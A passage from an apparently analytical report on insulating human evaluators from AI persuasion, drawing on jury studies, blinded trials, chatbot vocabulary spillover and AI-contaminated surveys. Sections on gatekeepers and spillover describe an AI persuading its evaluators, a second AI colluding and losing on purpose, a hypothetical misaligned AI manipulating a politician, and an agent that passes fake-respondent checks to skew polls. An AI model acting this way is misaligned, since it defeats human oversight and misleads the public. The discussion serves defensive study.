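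The American figure matters for DeliberationBench because its chatbot proposals use the American ratings. On most of those proposals, ratings did not change clearly more or less among people who deliberated than among people who did not. The panels may have been too small to detect more differences. If the changes in individual ratings between surveys have a standard deviation of 3 points, panels of 393 and 238 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 points or more, and the largest American effect was 0.6 points.

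Unequal participation also weakened the random assignment. The organisers divided interested people between the two panels at random, but only 39% of those they invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the survey-only panel completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people willing to fill in another questionnaire. In Germany, the two panels already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began.

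Subtracting the starting ratings doesn't fully solve this problem. The Germans who went on to deliberate began at 3.8 out of 10 on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots for anything, including romantic relationships, while the survey-only panel began at 4.8. The forum's estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 points, toward the panel's starting rating. At least three more of Germany's eight significant effects were also shifts toward the panel's starting rating. The discussions may have moderated the participants' views, but some of the shift may be the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the average (Section 1).

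The survey-only panel was unexposed to the forum but not to AI. About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT before the forum. Chang and colleagues compared them with the others and found that the two groups had generally similar views, which moved in the same direction. Where they differed, people who had never used a chatbot were usually more cautious, for example about letting chatbots be offensive. This is the closest the forum came to comparing people whom AI had influenced with people whom it hadn't, but it can't show that using chatbots made anyone less cautious, because cautious people may have avoided chatbots.

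The forum itself also increased exposure. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose between the two surveys in every country:

| Country | Had used a chatbot before the forum | Had used one after it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 59.5% | 71.3% |

In the United States, more than a quarter of the people who had never tried a chatbot at the first survey had tried one by the second. Participants also came to see AI more positively, and the share of Americans who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Some of the change that Chang and colleagues attribute to deliberation could therefore come from trying a chatbot. This complicates DeliberationBench, because its standard for judging an AI's influence on these topics already includes some influence from AI.

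Meta's third forum, in October 2024, moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Deciding how much an agent should do without being asked partly means deciding how much authority to give it. A survey on that question could at least ask people, before they give their first opinion, whether they have discussed it with an AI and which one. Organisers could then report answers separately for people who have and people who haven't. However, people who avoid AI altogether may hold unusual views, and even they may have heard its arguments from friends.

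## What courts and clinical trials show about shielding evaluators

The usefulness of an unexposed panel depends on how well it is shielded. Courts and medical researchers have spent decades keeping selected information from the people who judge a case or a treatment. Psychologists and statisticians have measured how well this works.

### What happens when jurors hear too much

In a jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear. Courts have three main ways to protect jurors from the rest:

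- **Exclusion:** the judge rules on disputed evidence before the jurors hear it. For example, she may keep out a confession that the police obtained illegally.
- **Instruction to disregard:** if a witness has already mentioned the confession, the judge tells the jurors to ignore it. Sklansky, writing in the *Stanford Law Review*, calls such instructions a familiar feature of American trials.
- **Sequestration:** court staff house the jurors together, usually in a hotel, and control what they read and whom they meet until they reach a verdict.

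Courts exclude evidence and sequester jurors to prevent exposure, but once jurors have heard inadmissible evidence, a judge can only try to undo the exposure by telling them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, jurors who hear such evidence convict more often than jurors who never hear it, even when the rest of the evidence is the same. Appeals courts still accept the instruction as sufficient protection for defendants.

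Telling jurors to disregard evidence can even make things worse. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) cites a 2000 review by Lieberman and Arndt, who concluded that such instructions are "relatively ineffective" at best and may draw jurors' attention to the forbidden evidence. According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, a lawyer's objection can do the same by showing jurors that the testimony worries her. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* describes some jurors who made the opposite mistake, trying so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they leaned towards the defendant. A court therefore can't correct for the exposure by assuming that it pushed every juror the same way.

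*Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 finding that jurors obeyed an instruction to disregard evidence when the judge ruled it unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. This suggests that asking a person to set aside an AI's arguments may not undo her exposure to them. Without being asked, she would ignore arguments that failed to convince her, but if they did convince her, she thinks they are sound, and an instruction to disregard them will seem to her like a technicality.

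### News before the trial

Jurors may also have read about the case before the court chose them. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 measured effects. News stories against the defendant made people more likely to think him guilty, and stories in his favour made them less likely to. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, whether the case was real, whether researchers counted the votes of individual jurors or whole juries, and what the comparison group had read. The comparison group raised the same difficulty in Section 6, where a chatbot's measured effect depended on what the unexposed people did instead.

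Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar, calls the effect of pretrial publicity massively overstated in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, and traces the belief in it to a literature review from the 1990s. Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, noted that judges, lawyers and jurors often say publicity rarely prejudices a trial, but that they rely on personal experience and anecdote, whereas systematic research shows that it can bias verdicts. Much of that research uses mock jurors, who know that nobody will go to prison, so the size of the effect may differ in real trials, though its direction seems fairly secure.

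Courts have also looked for ways to reduce bias in jurors who have seen news about a case. The federal court in western Washington made an educational video to reduce jurors' unconscious biases, and *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) describes a test of it on 330 undergraduates. Some read news about a murder case and others read unrelated articles. About nine days later they all watched the trial, some after seeing the video. Those who had read about the case were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce this bias. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) similarly concludes that jurors are typically wrong to be confident that they can ignore the news, as are judges who are confident that they can help jurors do so.

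### Sealing the jury room

Since instructions and training do so little, keeping jurors from hearing something in the first place seems to be the better protection. But enforcing this can require sequestration, which separates jurors from their families and work. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial lived in a hotel for about nine months. Courts don't sequester juries at random, so evidence about the burdens of sequestration comes mostly from individual cases rather than experiments.

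Sequestration also starts only after the court has chosen the jurors, so it can't shield them from news they have already read. To deal with earlier news, defence lawyers ask the court to move the trial or to reject potential jurors who have followed the case. An exposed juror who is still chosen can influence the others during sequestration.

Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy tested this with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarises their study, which they based on the real case of a babysitter charged with murdering a nine-month-old boy. Jurors read stories that favoured the prosecution, stories that favoured the defence, or neither. Some juries contained only one of these groups and others were mixed.

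According to the University of South Florida, where Ruva works, every jury made up entirely of people who had read stories against the prosecution voted to acquit. On mixed juries, these jurors passed their bias to jurors who had read nothing. Deliberation doesn't always spread bias. After deliberating, jurors who had read stories against the defendant voted much like those who had read none, because both groups became more lenient as they talked.

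An evaluation panel would face the same risk if one member had discussed the hospital closure with an AI that favoured it. The others would hear the AI's arguments from a colleague they trusted, without knowing their source. Such leaks are one reason some researchers assign whole communities, rather than individuals, to be exposed or unexposed. If panel members recorded their opinions separately before any discussion, that would at least preserve the views of the unexposed members.

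### Doctors who do not know who got the drug

Medicine has a cheaper way to shield evaluators. In a randomised clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or to the standard one or a placebo. A blinded outcome assessor then judges how each patient is doing without knowing which group the patient is in. Researchers use blinding because an assessor who hopes the treatment works may see improvement where there is none.

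Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, measured this bias by finding 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes called for personal judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated two odds ratios, which compare the odds of failure in the treated group with those in the control group, and divided one by the other:

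ratio = odds ratio from the unblinded assessor ÷ odds ratio from the blinded assessor

A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, which the paper describes as exaggerating the odds ratio by 36%.

A few mistakes are enough to produce a bias of this size. Suppose 100 patients get a treatment and 100 do not, and the blinded assessor counts 40 failures in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (50 ÷ 50), or 0.67. If the unblinded assessor counts 10 of the 40 treated failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.43, which is 0.64 times the blinded assessor's. The two assessors disagree on only 10 of the 200 patients, or 5%. In the actual trials, relabelling a median of 3% of patients was enough to remove the bias.

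Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on about 78% of patients in the median trial. Most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, with the bias coming from a small surplus in one direction. The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about all patients, but especially treated ones, recording 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. Similarly, if officials exposed to an AI and those not exposed agreed on most of its recommendations, an auditor might conclude that exposure hardly mattered, even if the exposed officials had favoured the AI in every disagreement.

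### A larger study that found no average difference

Eight years later, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no such bias on average. Hróbjartsson worked on both studies.

| | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Moustgaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Two assessors of the same outcome in the same trial | Trials with blinded assessors and other trials without them |
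| Number of trials | 21 | 397 |
| Average ratio | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.43 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. Two assessors who judge the same outcome in one trial differ in little except what they know, whereas separate trials also differ in other ways. For example, unblinded trials may be less strict about which patients they accept and how closely those patients follow the treatment, so the treatment may actually work less well in them, which would hide some of the exaggeration. Moustgaard and colleagues mention this possibility, but they expect that differences between trials would more often make a lack of blinding look worse than it is.

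The bias may also be large in some trials and absent in most. If unblinded assessors produced a ratio of 0.64 in a quarter of the trials and had no effect in the rest, the average would be about 0.89, which is inside Moustgaard's interval. Hróbjartsson and colleagues thought bias depends on how strongly assessors want a particular result, which varies unpredictably between trials, and they advised against using their 36% as a standard correction.

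*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from comparisons between trials as less certain. I think the within-trial result is the better guide for insulating an AI's evaluators, because it concerns evaluators who have a reason to lean one way, and an AI that wanted approval would try to give its evaluators such a reason. The between-trial evidence suggests that exposure often does little harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result but still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

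### When the treatment reveals itself

Hiding a label doesn't help if the assessor can work it out. In *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression*, the blinded raters guessed the treatment correctly for 85% to 91% of patients on ketamine and 87% to 97% of those on midazolam, the sedative used for comparison. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, which compared psilocybin with niacin, the blinded rater guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients a year after treatment. Random guesses would be right about half the time.

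Few researchers check whether the blinding in their trials held. A University of Toronto team reviewed 112 randomised trials of psychedelic drugs and found that only 33 had done so. The problem is wider than psychedelics. For *The risk of unblinding was infrequently and incompletely reported*, Bello, Moustgaard and Hróbjartsson sampled 300 blinded trials from 2010 and found that only 24 of the publications explicitly reported the risk that the blinding would fail.

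Leaks can also be accidental. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* mentions a patient's passing comment, or a practice sheet by the bed that only treated patients received. Most of that trial's assessors were physiotherapists, and 14 of the 18 who answered a survey expected the extra training to work, so a leak could have biased their assessments.

An evaluator can correctly guess hidden information without a leak. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* raises the possibility that assessors in a stroke trial who believed in the treatment saw a patient doing well and inferred that he had received it. Testing an insulated judge by asking for a guess would produce the same ambiguity. If officials compare two hospital plans without knowing which one the AI prefers, and then guess correctly, they may have recognised its writing style or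 assumed that a clever AI would prefer the plan they liked.

### What the evaluator loses

A blinded assessor in a clinical trial loses almost no useful information. She can judge whether a wound has healed without knowing who received the drug, and she can still examine the wound as closely as she likes. Jurors can lose much more, because courts exclude illegally obtained confessions even when they may be true. Courts do this partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as discouraging the police from doing it again.

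An AI's case for closing the small hospital contains both kinds of information. Officials can judge the closure without knowing that an AI proposed it or how confident the AI was. But they need the facts about patient transfers from Section 5, so someone has to separate those facts from the persuasive language.

### Who decides what gets through

In court, the trial judge decides which disputed evidence the jurors hear. She examines it, often while they are out of the room, and the lawyers for each side argue about whether to admit it. If she gets it wrong, the losing side can appeal. In a clinical trial, the organisers hold the list of who received which treatment and decide what to tell the assessors. Nobody opposes them in person, but outsiders can challenge them later. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers who claim blinding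 to describe how they achieved it, so that regulators and rival scientists can look for faults.

Both arrangements depend on a trusted gatekeeper and on opponents who can contest her decisions. They are harder to copy when the AI is the best-informed party. The gatekeeper must read the AI's arguments to filter them, so she is exposed even if the evaluators are not. A trial judge who reads an inadmissible confession can do only limited damage, because the jury decides the verdict. But an AI could influence the evaluators by persuading the gatekeeper, just as it could by persuading the officials who prepare the background in Section 2.

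The gatekeeper can strike out an emotional story, but she may not notice an omission, such as the shortage of winter beds in Section 5. In court, the opposing lawyer would bring up the omission because she has a reason to look for it and access to the other side's documents.

Several people or systems could play the opponent, and each has a weakness:

- **A human critic**, such as a doctor at the small hospital, has a strong reason to look for omissions. With the power to demand records, she could find the bed figures, but she might not follow a long calculation.
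- **A second AI** could follow the calculation. But as with the debaters in Section 4, it might share the first one's aims and lose on purpose.
- **The AI's developer** knows the system best, but profits if officials approve its plans. Like the physiotherapists, its staff probably expect it to do well.

A human critic and a second AI together would be better than either alone if they fail independently. Suppose the gatekeeper lets through 30% of the AI's misleading claims and the opponents miss 40% of those. Then 12% of the misleading claims reach the evaluators. But if the gatekeeper and the opponents both get their facts from the same AI, they will tend to miss the same claims, and close to 30% could reach the evaluators.

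Designers can also leave the gatekeeper less to judge by choosing in advance which figures the evaluators will see, as in Section 2. The gatekeeper would then enforce a list instead of weighing arguments, but the opponents would need a way to propose additions. They should do this where the evaluators can't hear, since objecting to evidence in front of a jury can make it seem more important.

Even a good gatekeeper will sometimes fail, so courts and clinical trials both have ways to replace evaluators who have been exposed. A judge who thinks that no instruction can repair the damage may declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors. The organisers of the spinal injury trial recommend having a second blinded assessor ready to step in. An AI's evaluators could also have substitutes, but only as long as there are people who have not heard the AI's case.

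## Signs that AI influence reaches people who do not use it

Unexposed panels get harder to find as more people talk to AI systems, just as a court struggles to find new jurors once excluded evidence is widely known. AI may still influence people who have never used a chatbot, through the news they read or colleagues who use one.

Insulated judges and unexposed panels work only if persuasion does not pass from person to person. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a list of protective measures for AI developers, includes this assumption under the name "Non-Infection". It assumes that an AI can't persuade Alice in a way that enables her to persuade Bob by a similar method, if she lacked that ability before. It is plausible that Alice wouldn't acquire the AI's skill. The AI in Section 1 that beat expert debaters relied mostly on the volume of its claims, which Alice can't match in conversation.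 But she can repeat the claims that convinced her, and Bob may find them easier to believe from a friend.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that refusing to use AI would not fully protect someone from its influence. It describes a politician whose AI tries to make her distrust a longtime adviser. The AI tells her directly not to trust him, but her chief of staff also remarks that he has been absent lately, a think tank uses AI to fabricate a report that his record is bad, and constituents send angry emails, some of them synthetic. If she had refused to use AI, she would have missed only the AI's direct advice.

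The post deliberately assumes a dishonest AI far more capable than today's, but an ordinary AI could also cause one weakness it shows. Suppose the politician starts out 50% sure that the adviser is disloyal, and each independent source would double the odds. Six independent sources would raise her estimate to about 98%. If all six are repeating one AI, they should count as one source, which would raise it only to 67%. She can't easily tell whether the sources are independent.

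### What spillover does to a measured effect

Let *s* be the share of the AI's effect that reaches the unexposed panel through other people or the media. The gap between the panels is then

measured gap = (1 − *s*) × true effect

In the Section 6 example, the measured gap was 25 points, but a newspaper story may have moved the unexposed panel by 5 points. If it did, and the journalist got the idea for the story from the AI, the true effect was 30 points and *s* was one sixth.

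The table shows how a 30-point effect changes as more of it spills over. The last column gives the number of people each panel needs, calculated with the formula from Section 6.

| Share that reaches the unexposed panel (*s*) | Measured gap | People needed per panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 44 |
| One sixth | 25 points | 63 |
| One half | 15 points | 175 |
| Nine tenths | 3 points | 4,356 |
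| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

The gap between users and non-users would be zero if an AI changed nobody's mind or if it changed everyone's equally. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 1 − *s* if they knew *s*, the fraction of the effect on users that also reaches non-users. Without *s*, they can't tell whether a measured gap of 25 points reflects a true effect of 25 points (*s* = 0) or 50 points (*s* = 0.5).

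Spillover can also be negative. If people who hear that an AI favours the closure become suspicious and turn against the closure, the unexposed panel moves in the opposite direction and the gap between the exposed and unexposed panels overstates the effect. With *s* at −0.2, a true effect of 25 points would look like 30.

### Chatbot words in human speech

The best field evidence that AI influence spreads through a population comes from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did, so researchers could look for those words in human speech.

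Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a paper they have since extended with data up to April 2026, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They chose podcasts because a chatbot can put "delve" into someone's essay without the writer ever adopting the word, but a person talking without a script has to produce it herself. They trained a classifier to pick out unscripted episodes, then estimated ChatGPT's effect as follows:

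1. They asked OpenAI's models to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions.
2. For each favoured word, they built a "synthetic control" from words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. They weighted these so that, before the release in November 2022, the mixture rose and fell in step with the favoured word.
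3. They compared the favoured word with its synthetic control after the release.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The difference was 32% in education podcasts, though that result could be chance, 31% in business podcasts, and 9% in a sample of all kinds of podcast. In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7% less common than its control. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

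This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk. It is much weaker evidence about people who don't use ChatGPT, because nobody recorded which speakers did. Hosts of technology podcasts were probably among its first users. If half of the speakers used it and only they changed, their rate of saying "delve" would have had to rise by 88% for the average to rise by 44%.

An experiment in the same paper makes a rise of that size among users believable. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. But everyone in the experiment had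 direct contact with the AI.

To show how a word could spread further, the researchers simulated a network of speakers who copy one another, except for one source that never changes its word. When that source was a well-connected hub, as a popular chatbot is, the word spread much further than when the source was an ordinary speaker, and it reached people with no direct link to the hub. The simulation shows that this is possible, but the result follows from the assumption that people copy their contacts.

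"Delve" is also an example of negative spillover. Its use peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Some speakers may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot. People could also avoid opinions they associate with AI, so a panel of people who dislike AI might move away from whatever AI recommends.

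ChatGPT may also have changed the use of the comparison words that served as the study's controls. Yakura and colleagues picked words that the models treated neutrally, but they say they can't rule this out.

### Later checks on vocabulary

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) checked the result on a smaller set of 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Use of the 20 AI-associated words found there rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Only five of the 20 rose significantly individually, and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate by Yakura and colleagues, but only from roughly 30 uses to 50, which could be chance.

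Other explanations could account for part of the rise. One of the five words that rose significantly is "align", which people in technology use when they discuss AI alignment. Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, also makes up more of the later half of the sample (about 31% of the words, up from 21%). Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already moving that way.

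Written evidence covers far more text but is harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. On average, AI-associated words became 15.1% more common, while ordinary words matched to them became 4.5% less common. In eight of the languages, however, the AI-associated words became less common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common both in the abstracts of machine learning papers and in talks at the same conferences. The speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped to write.

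*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that such shifts in register mix text drafted by a model with text by people whose own vocabulary has changed. A journalist who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph has not been influenced in the sense that matters for an unexposed panel, though her readers may be.

The shift is also limited in size. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tested 14,484 common words in scientific papers and found that slightly over a thousand had changed in frequency. It treats this as negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in those papers. But it is about 7% of the words tested, which seems the fairer comparison, since most of those millions must be rare terms that few writers would use.

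All of this evidence concerns style. People have little reason to defend "explore" against "delve", but a villager has strong reasons to defend her view of the local hospital, so values would probably spread more slowly than words. But people can pick up a word without noticing, so panel members' own reports are not a reliable way to tell whether AI has influenced them.

### Bias that people pick up from AI output

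In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people glanced at groups of 12 faces and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, and participants working alone classified 49.9% of the groups as more sad. They then did the task with an AI that was biased towards "more sad", answering each time before they saw the AI's answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose to 56.3%, and in the last round it was 61.4%. Since they answered first, they had learned the AI's bias and were not just copying its answers.

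In a variation of the experiment, some people received the AI's answers but believed they came from another participant. Their share of "more sad" answers still rose, from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last, compared with a rise from 50.7% to 61.4% among people who knew the answers came from an AI. So a bias that starts in an AI can influence people who think they are listening to a person, though less strongly. A colleague passing on an AI's judgments would mix them with her own, which would probably weaken the effect further.

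The other relevant experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the AI's pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. A control group viewed abstract patterns instead.

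| Group | Chose a white man before | Chose a white man after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed AI images | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Viewed abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The two changes differ by about 7 points. Participants saw the image generator's output for a moment, as people do when they scroll past an advertisement, and never used the generator themselves. Refusing to use AI therefore doesn't prevent this kind of exposure. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online.

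The experiment shows a change in what people expect a financial manager to look like, an expectation somewhere between a factual belief and a stereotype. Glickman and Sharot did not ask participants who ought to get the job, so the experiment can't show that anyone's values changed. The second round came straight after the viewing, so the images may just have been fresh in people's minds. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. They also didn't test whether someone who had seen the images could pass the bias on to a friend who had not. That test would be fairly easy to run, and it would measure *s* directly for one kind of judgment.

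### AI-written answers in opinion surveys

Survey researchers may also measure influence that never happened, because some respondents let an AI answer for them. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) links this habit to written answers becoming more alike. That similarity would look like converging opinions, but people's views could be as varied as before.

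*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of respondents on Prolific, a recruitment platform, reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. If the public were evenly split on the hospital closure, 34% of people used a chatbot to write their answers, and 80% of the chatbot's answers favoured the closure, researchers would record about 60% support even though nobody had changed their mind.

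Westwood also built an AI agent that completed whole surveys under invented identities. It almost always passed the standard checks for inattentive or fake respondents, and he showed that someone could instruct such an agent to push a poll in a chosen direction. His experiment did not measure how often this happens.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often survey respondents look like AI. They selected five tests that AI agents often failed and people questioned in person rarely did, then ran the same survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test was 6.0% on Prolific and 41.0% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, compared with 2.4% among the people questioned in person. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted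 text.

Their survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04. The average on MTurk was 2.33, against 0.86 in person. Once the researchers removed the MTurk respondents who had failed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average could have been due to chance. A developer who used the full MTurk panel to measure opinions of AI would have greatly overestimated people's approval. But a person who lets an AI answer her survey probably does think it acceptable, so some of the high ratings may be sincere.

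Researchers disagree about how many online survey responses are written by AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-written, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool. The flagged answers were of poor quality, so the study's researchers suspected older scripted bots rather than modern chatbots.

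Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood treats three things as one: people who get help from an AI, people who give an AI a survey link, and agents that keep up a false identity on a platform without human involvement. They think he has not shown that the last of these happens in practice. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest failure rate on Prolific, which gives some independent support to the company's claims about its respondents.

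Not all suspicious survey answers come from AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that respondents who look like bots are often people abroad with little English who take surveys for money. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of its Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That figure probably overstates AI use, since people also paste from their own notes.

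Contamination shrinks the gap between panels in the same way as spillover. If a share *c* of the answers in both panels comes from AI, and the AI answers the same way in both, then

measured gap = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*) × true effect

If *s* is one sixth, a 30-point effect would be measured as 23.5 points when *c* is 6% and as less than 15 when *c* is 41%. Agents could also widen the gap. Westwood found that an agent can guess what result the researchers hope for and give answers that support it, so agents in the exposed panel might report a change of mind that no person had.

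Tests reduce this error, and questioning people face to face nearly removes it but costs more. Zhang and colleagues warn that any tests will need replacing as AI agents improve. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an agent that has never used shampoo can answer a survey about it fluently. An agent could describe the anxiety of waiting for an ambulance just as fluently.

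### People who avoid AI

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release, and Yakura and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots. Governments use them too. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the US Defense Secretary announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Meta's community forum (Section 6) provides more useful figures for comparing users' opinions with those of non-users, though they date from late 2023. About 71% of the American participants had used a chatbot by the end of the forum, and the share has very probably grown since.

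Non-users have become hard to separate from users. If 71% of people use chatbots and someone has five close contacts picked at random, the chance that none of them is a user is 0.29⁵, or about 0.2%. People who avoid AI probably have friends who avoid it too, but even if 70% of their friends did, the chance would be only about 17%, so about five in six non-users would have a close contact who uses AI.

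These figures overstate exposure on any particular question because they count anyone who has tried a chatbot. A friend who once asked one for a recipe, for example, is unlikely to pass on its views about hospitals. But the figures also leave out exposure through newspapers, advertisements and official documents.

People who avoid AI also differ from those who use it. In the Meta forum they tended to be more cautious, and they may have been so before any contact with chatbots. If 40% of non-users and 60% of users support the closure, but the two groups already differed by 12 points before chatbots existed, only 8 points of the 20-point gap could be due to AI.

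Long-running surveys that question the same people every year or two could provide that missing figure. Researchers could find out which respondents use AI today and look up what each group said in 2021. The difference-in-differences calculation from Section 6 would then remove the differences that existed from the start, but not the influence non-users have received from others or the effect of anything else that happened to only one group. For example, AI users may also be more likely to work in offices that reorganised in those years.

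### Randomising whole communities

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. If half of a village gets a vaccine, the other half catches less disease too, so comparing the two halves understates the vaccine's effect. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) shows how to measure it by randomising twice. Researchers first randomly assign whole groups to different levels of treatment, then randomly choose which individuals in each group receive it.

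Applied to an AI that favours the hospital closure, the design might produce these results, which are invented:

| Villagers | Support for the closure |
|---|---|
| Talked with the AI, in villages where half the people did | 70% |
| Did not talk with it, in the same villages | 50% |
| Lived in villages where nobody did | 40% |

Hudgens and Halloran separate three effects. The direct effect is the difference between people in the same villages who did and did not talk with the AI, here 20 points. The indirect effect is the difference between the two kinds of village among people who did not talk with it, here 10 points. The total effect is their sum, 30 points, so *s* is one third (10 ÷ 30). An ordinary experiment that compared individuals within a village would have measured only the 20-point direct effect. By varying the share of villagers who talk with the AI, researchers could also measure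 how spillover grows as more people use it.

The method requires many more participants, because people in the same village tend to think alike, and each additional person there adds less information. The number needed increases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people questioned in each village, and *ρ* is the correlation between the opinions of people in the same village. With 100 people per village and a *ρ* of just 0.05, the factor is about 6. An experiment that randomised individuals would need about 392 people in each group to detect a 10-point effect. Detecting the 10-point indirect effect would take about 2,330 people in each group, or 24 villages of each kind. A 5-point indirect effect would require 94 villages of each kind.

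A bigger problem than cost is that the design can't account for influence that passes between villages, for instance through a regional newspaper or a member of parliament who consults the same AI as the villagers. Using whole countries instead would leave too few groups, and those groups may not be separate either. AI-associated words rose in 26 of the 34 languages in the news-writing study, so a language barrier doesn't seem to keep the influence out.

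Randomising communities also can't show what people would value if chatbots had never existed, if every community already uses them. People in the villages where nobody talked with the AI about the closure would still talk with chatbots about other subjects. The experiment would measure only the effect of one additional exposure, which is useful to a health authority that wants to know how far a particular AI has moved opinion on a particular plan.

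The design also has ethical limits. Villagers who agree to take part can expect to hear arguments for closing their hospital, but their neighbours may be influenced without having agreed to anything. A better consent form can't solve this, because the study is meant to measure influence on people who didn't choose it.

### Isolated groups

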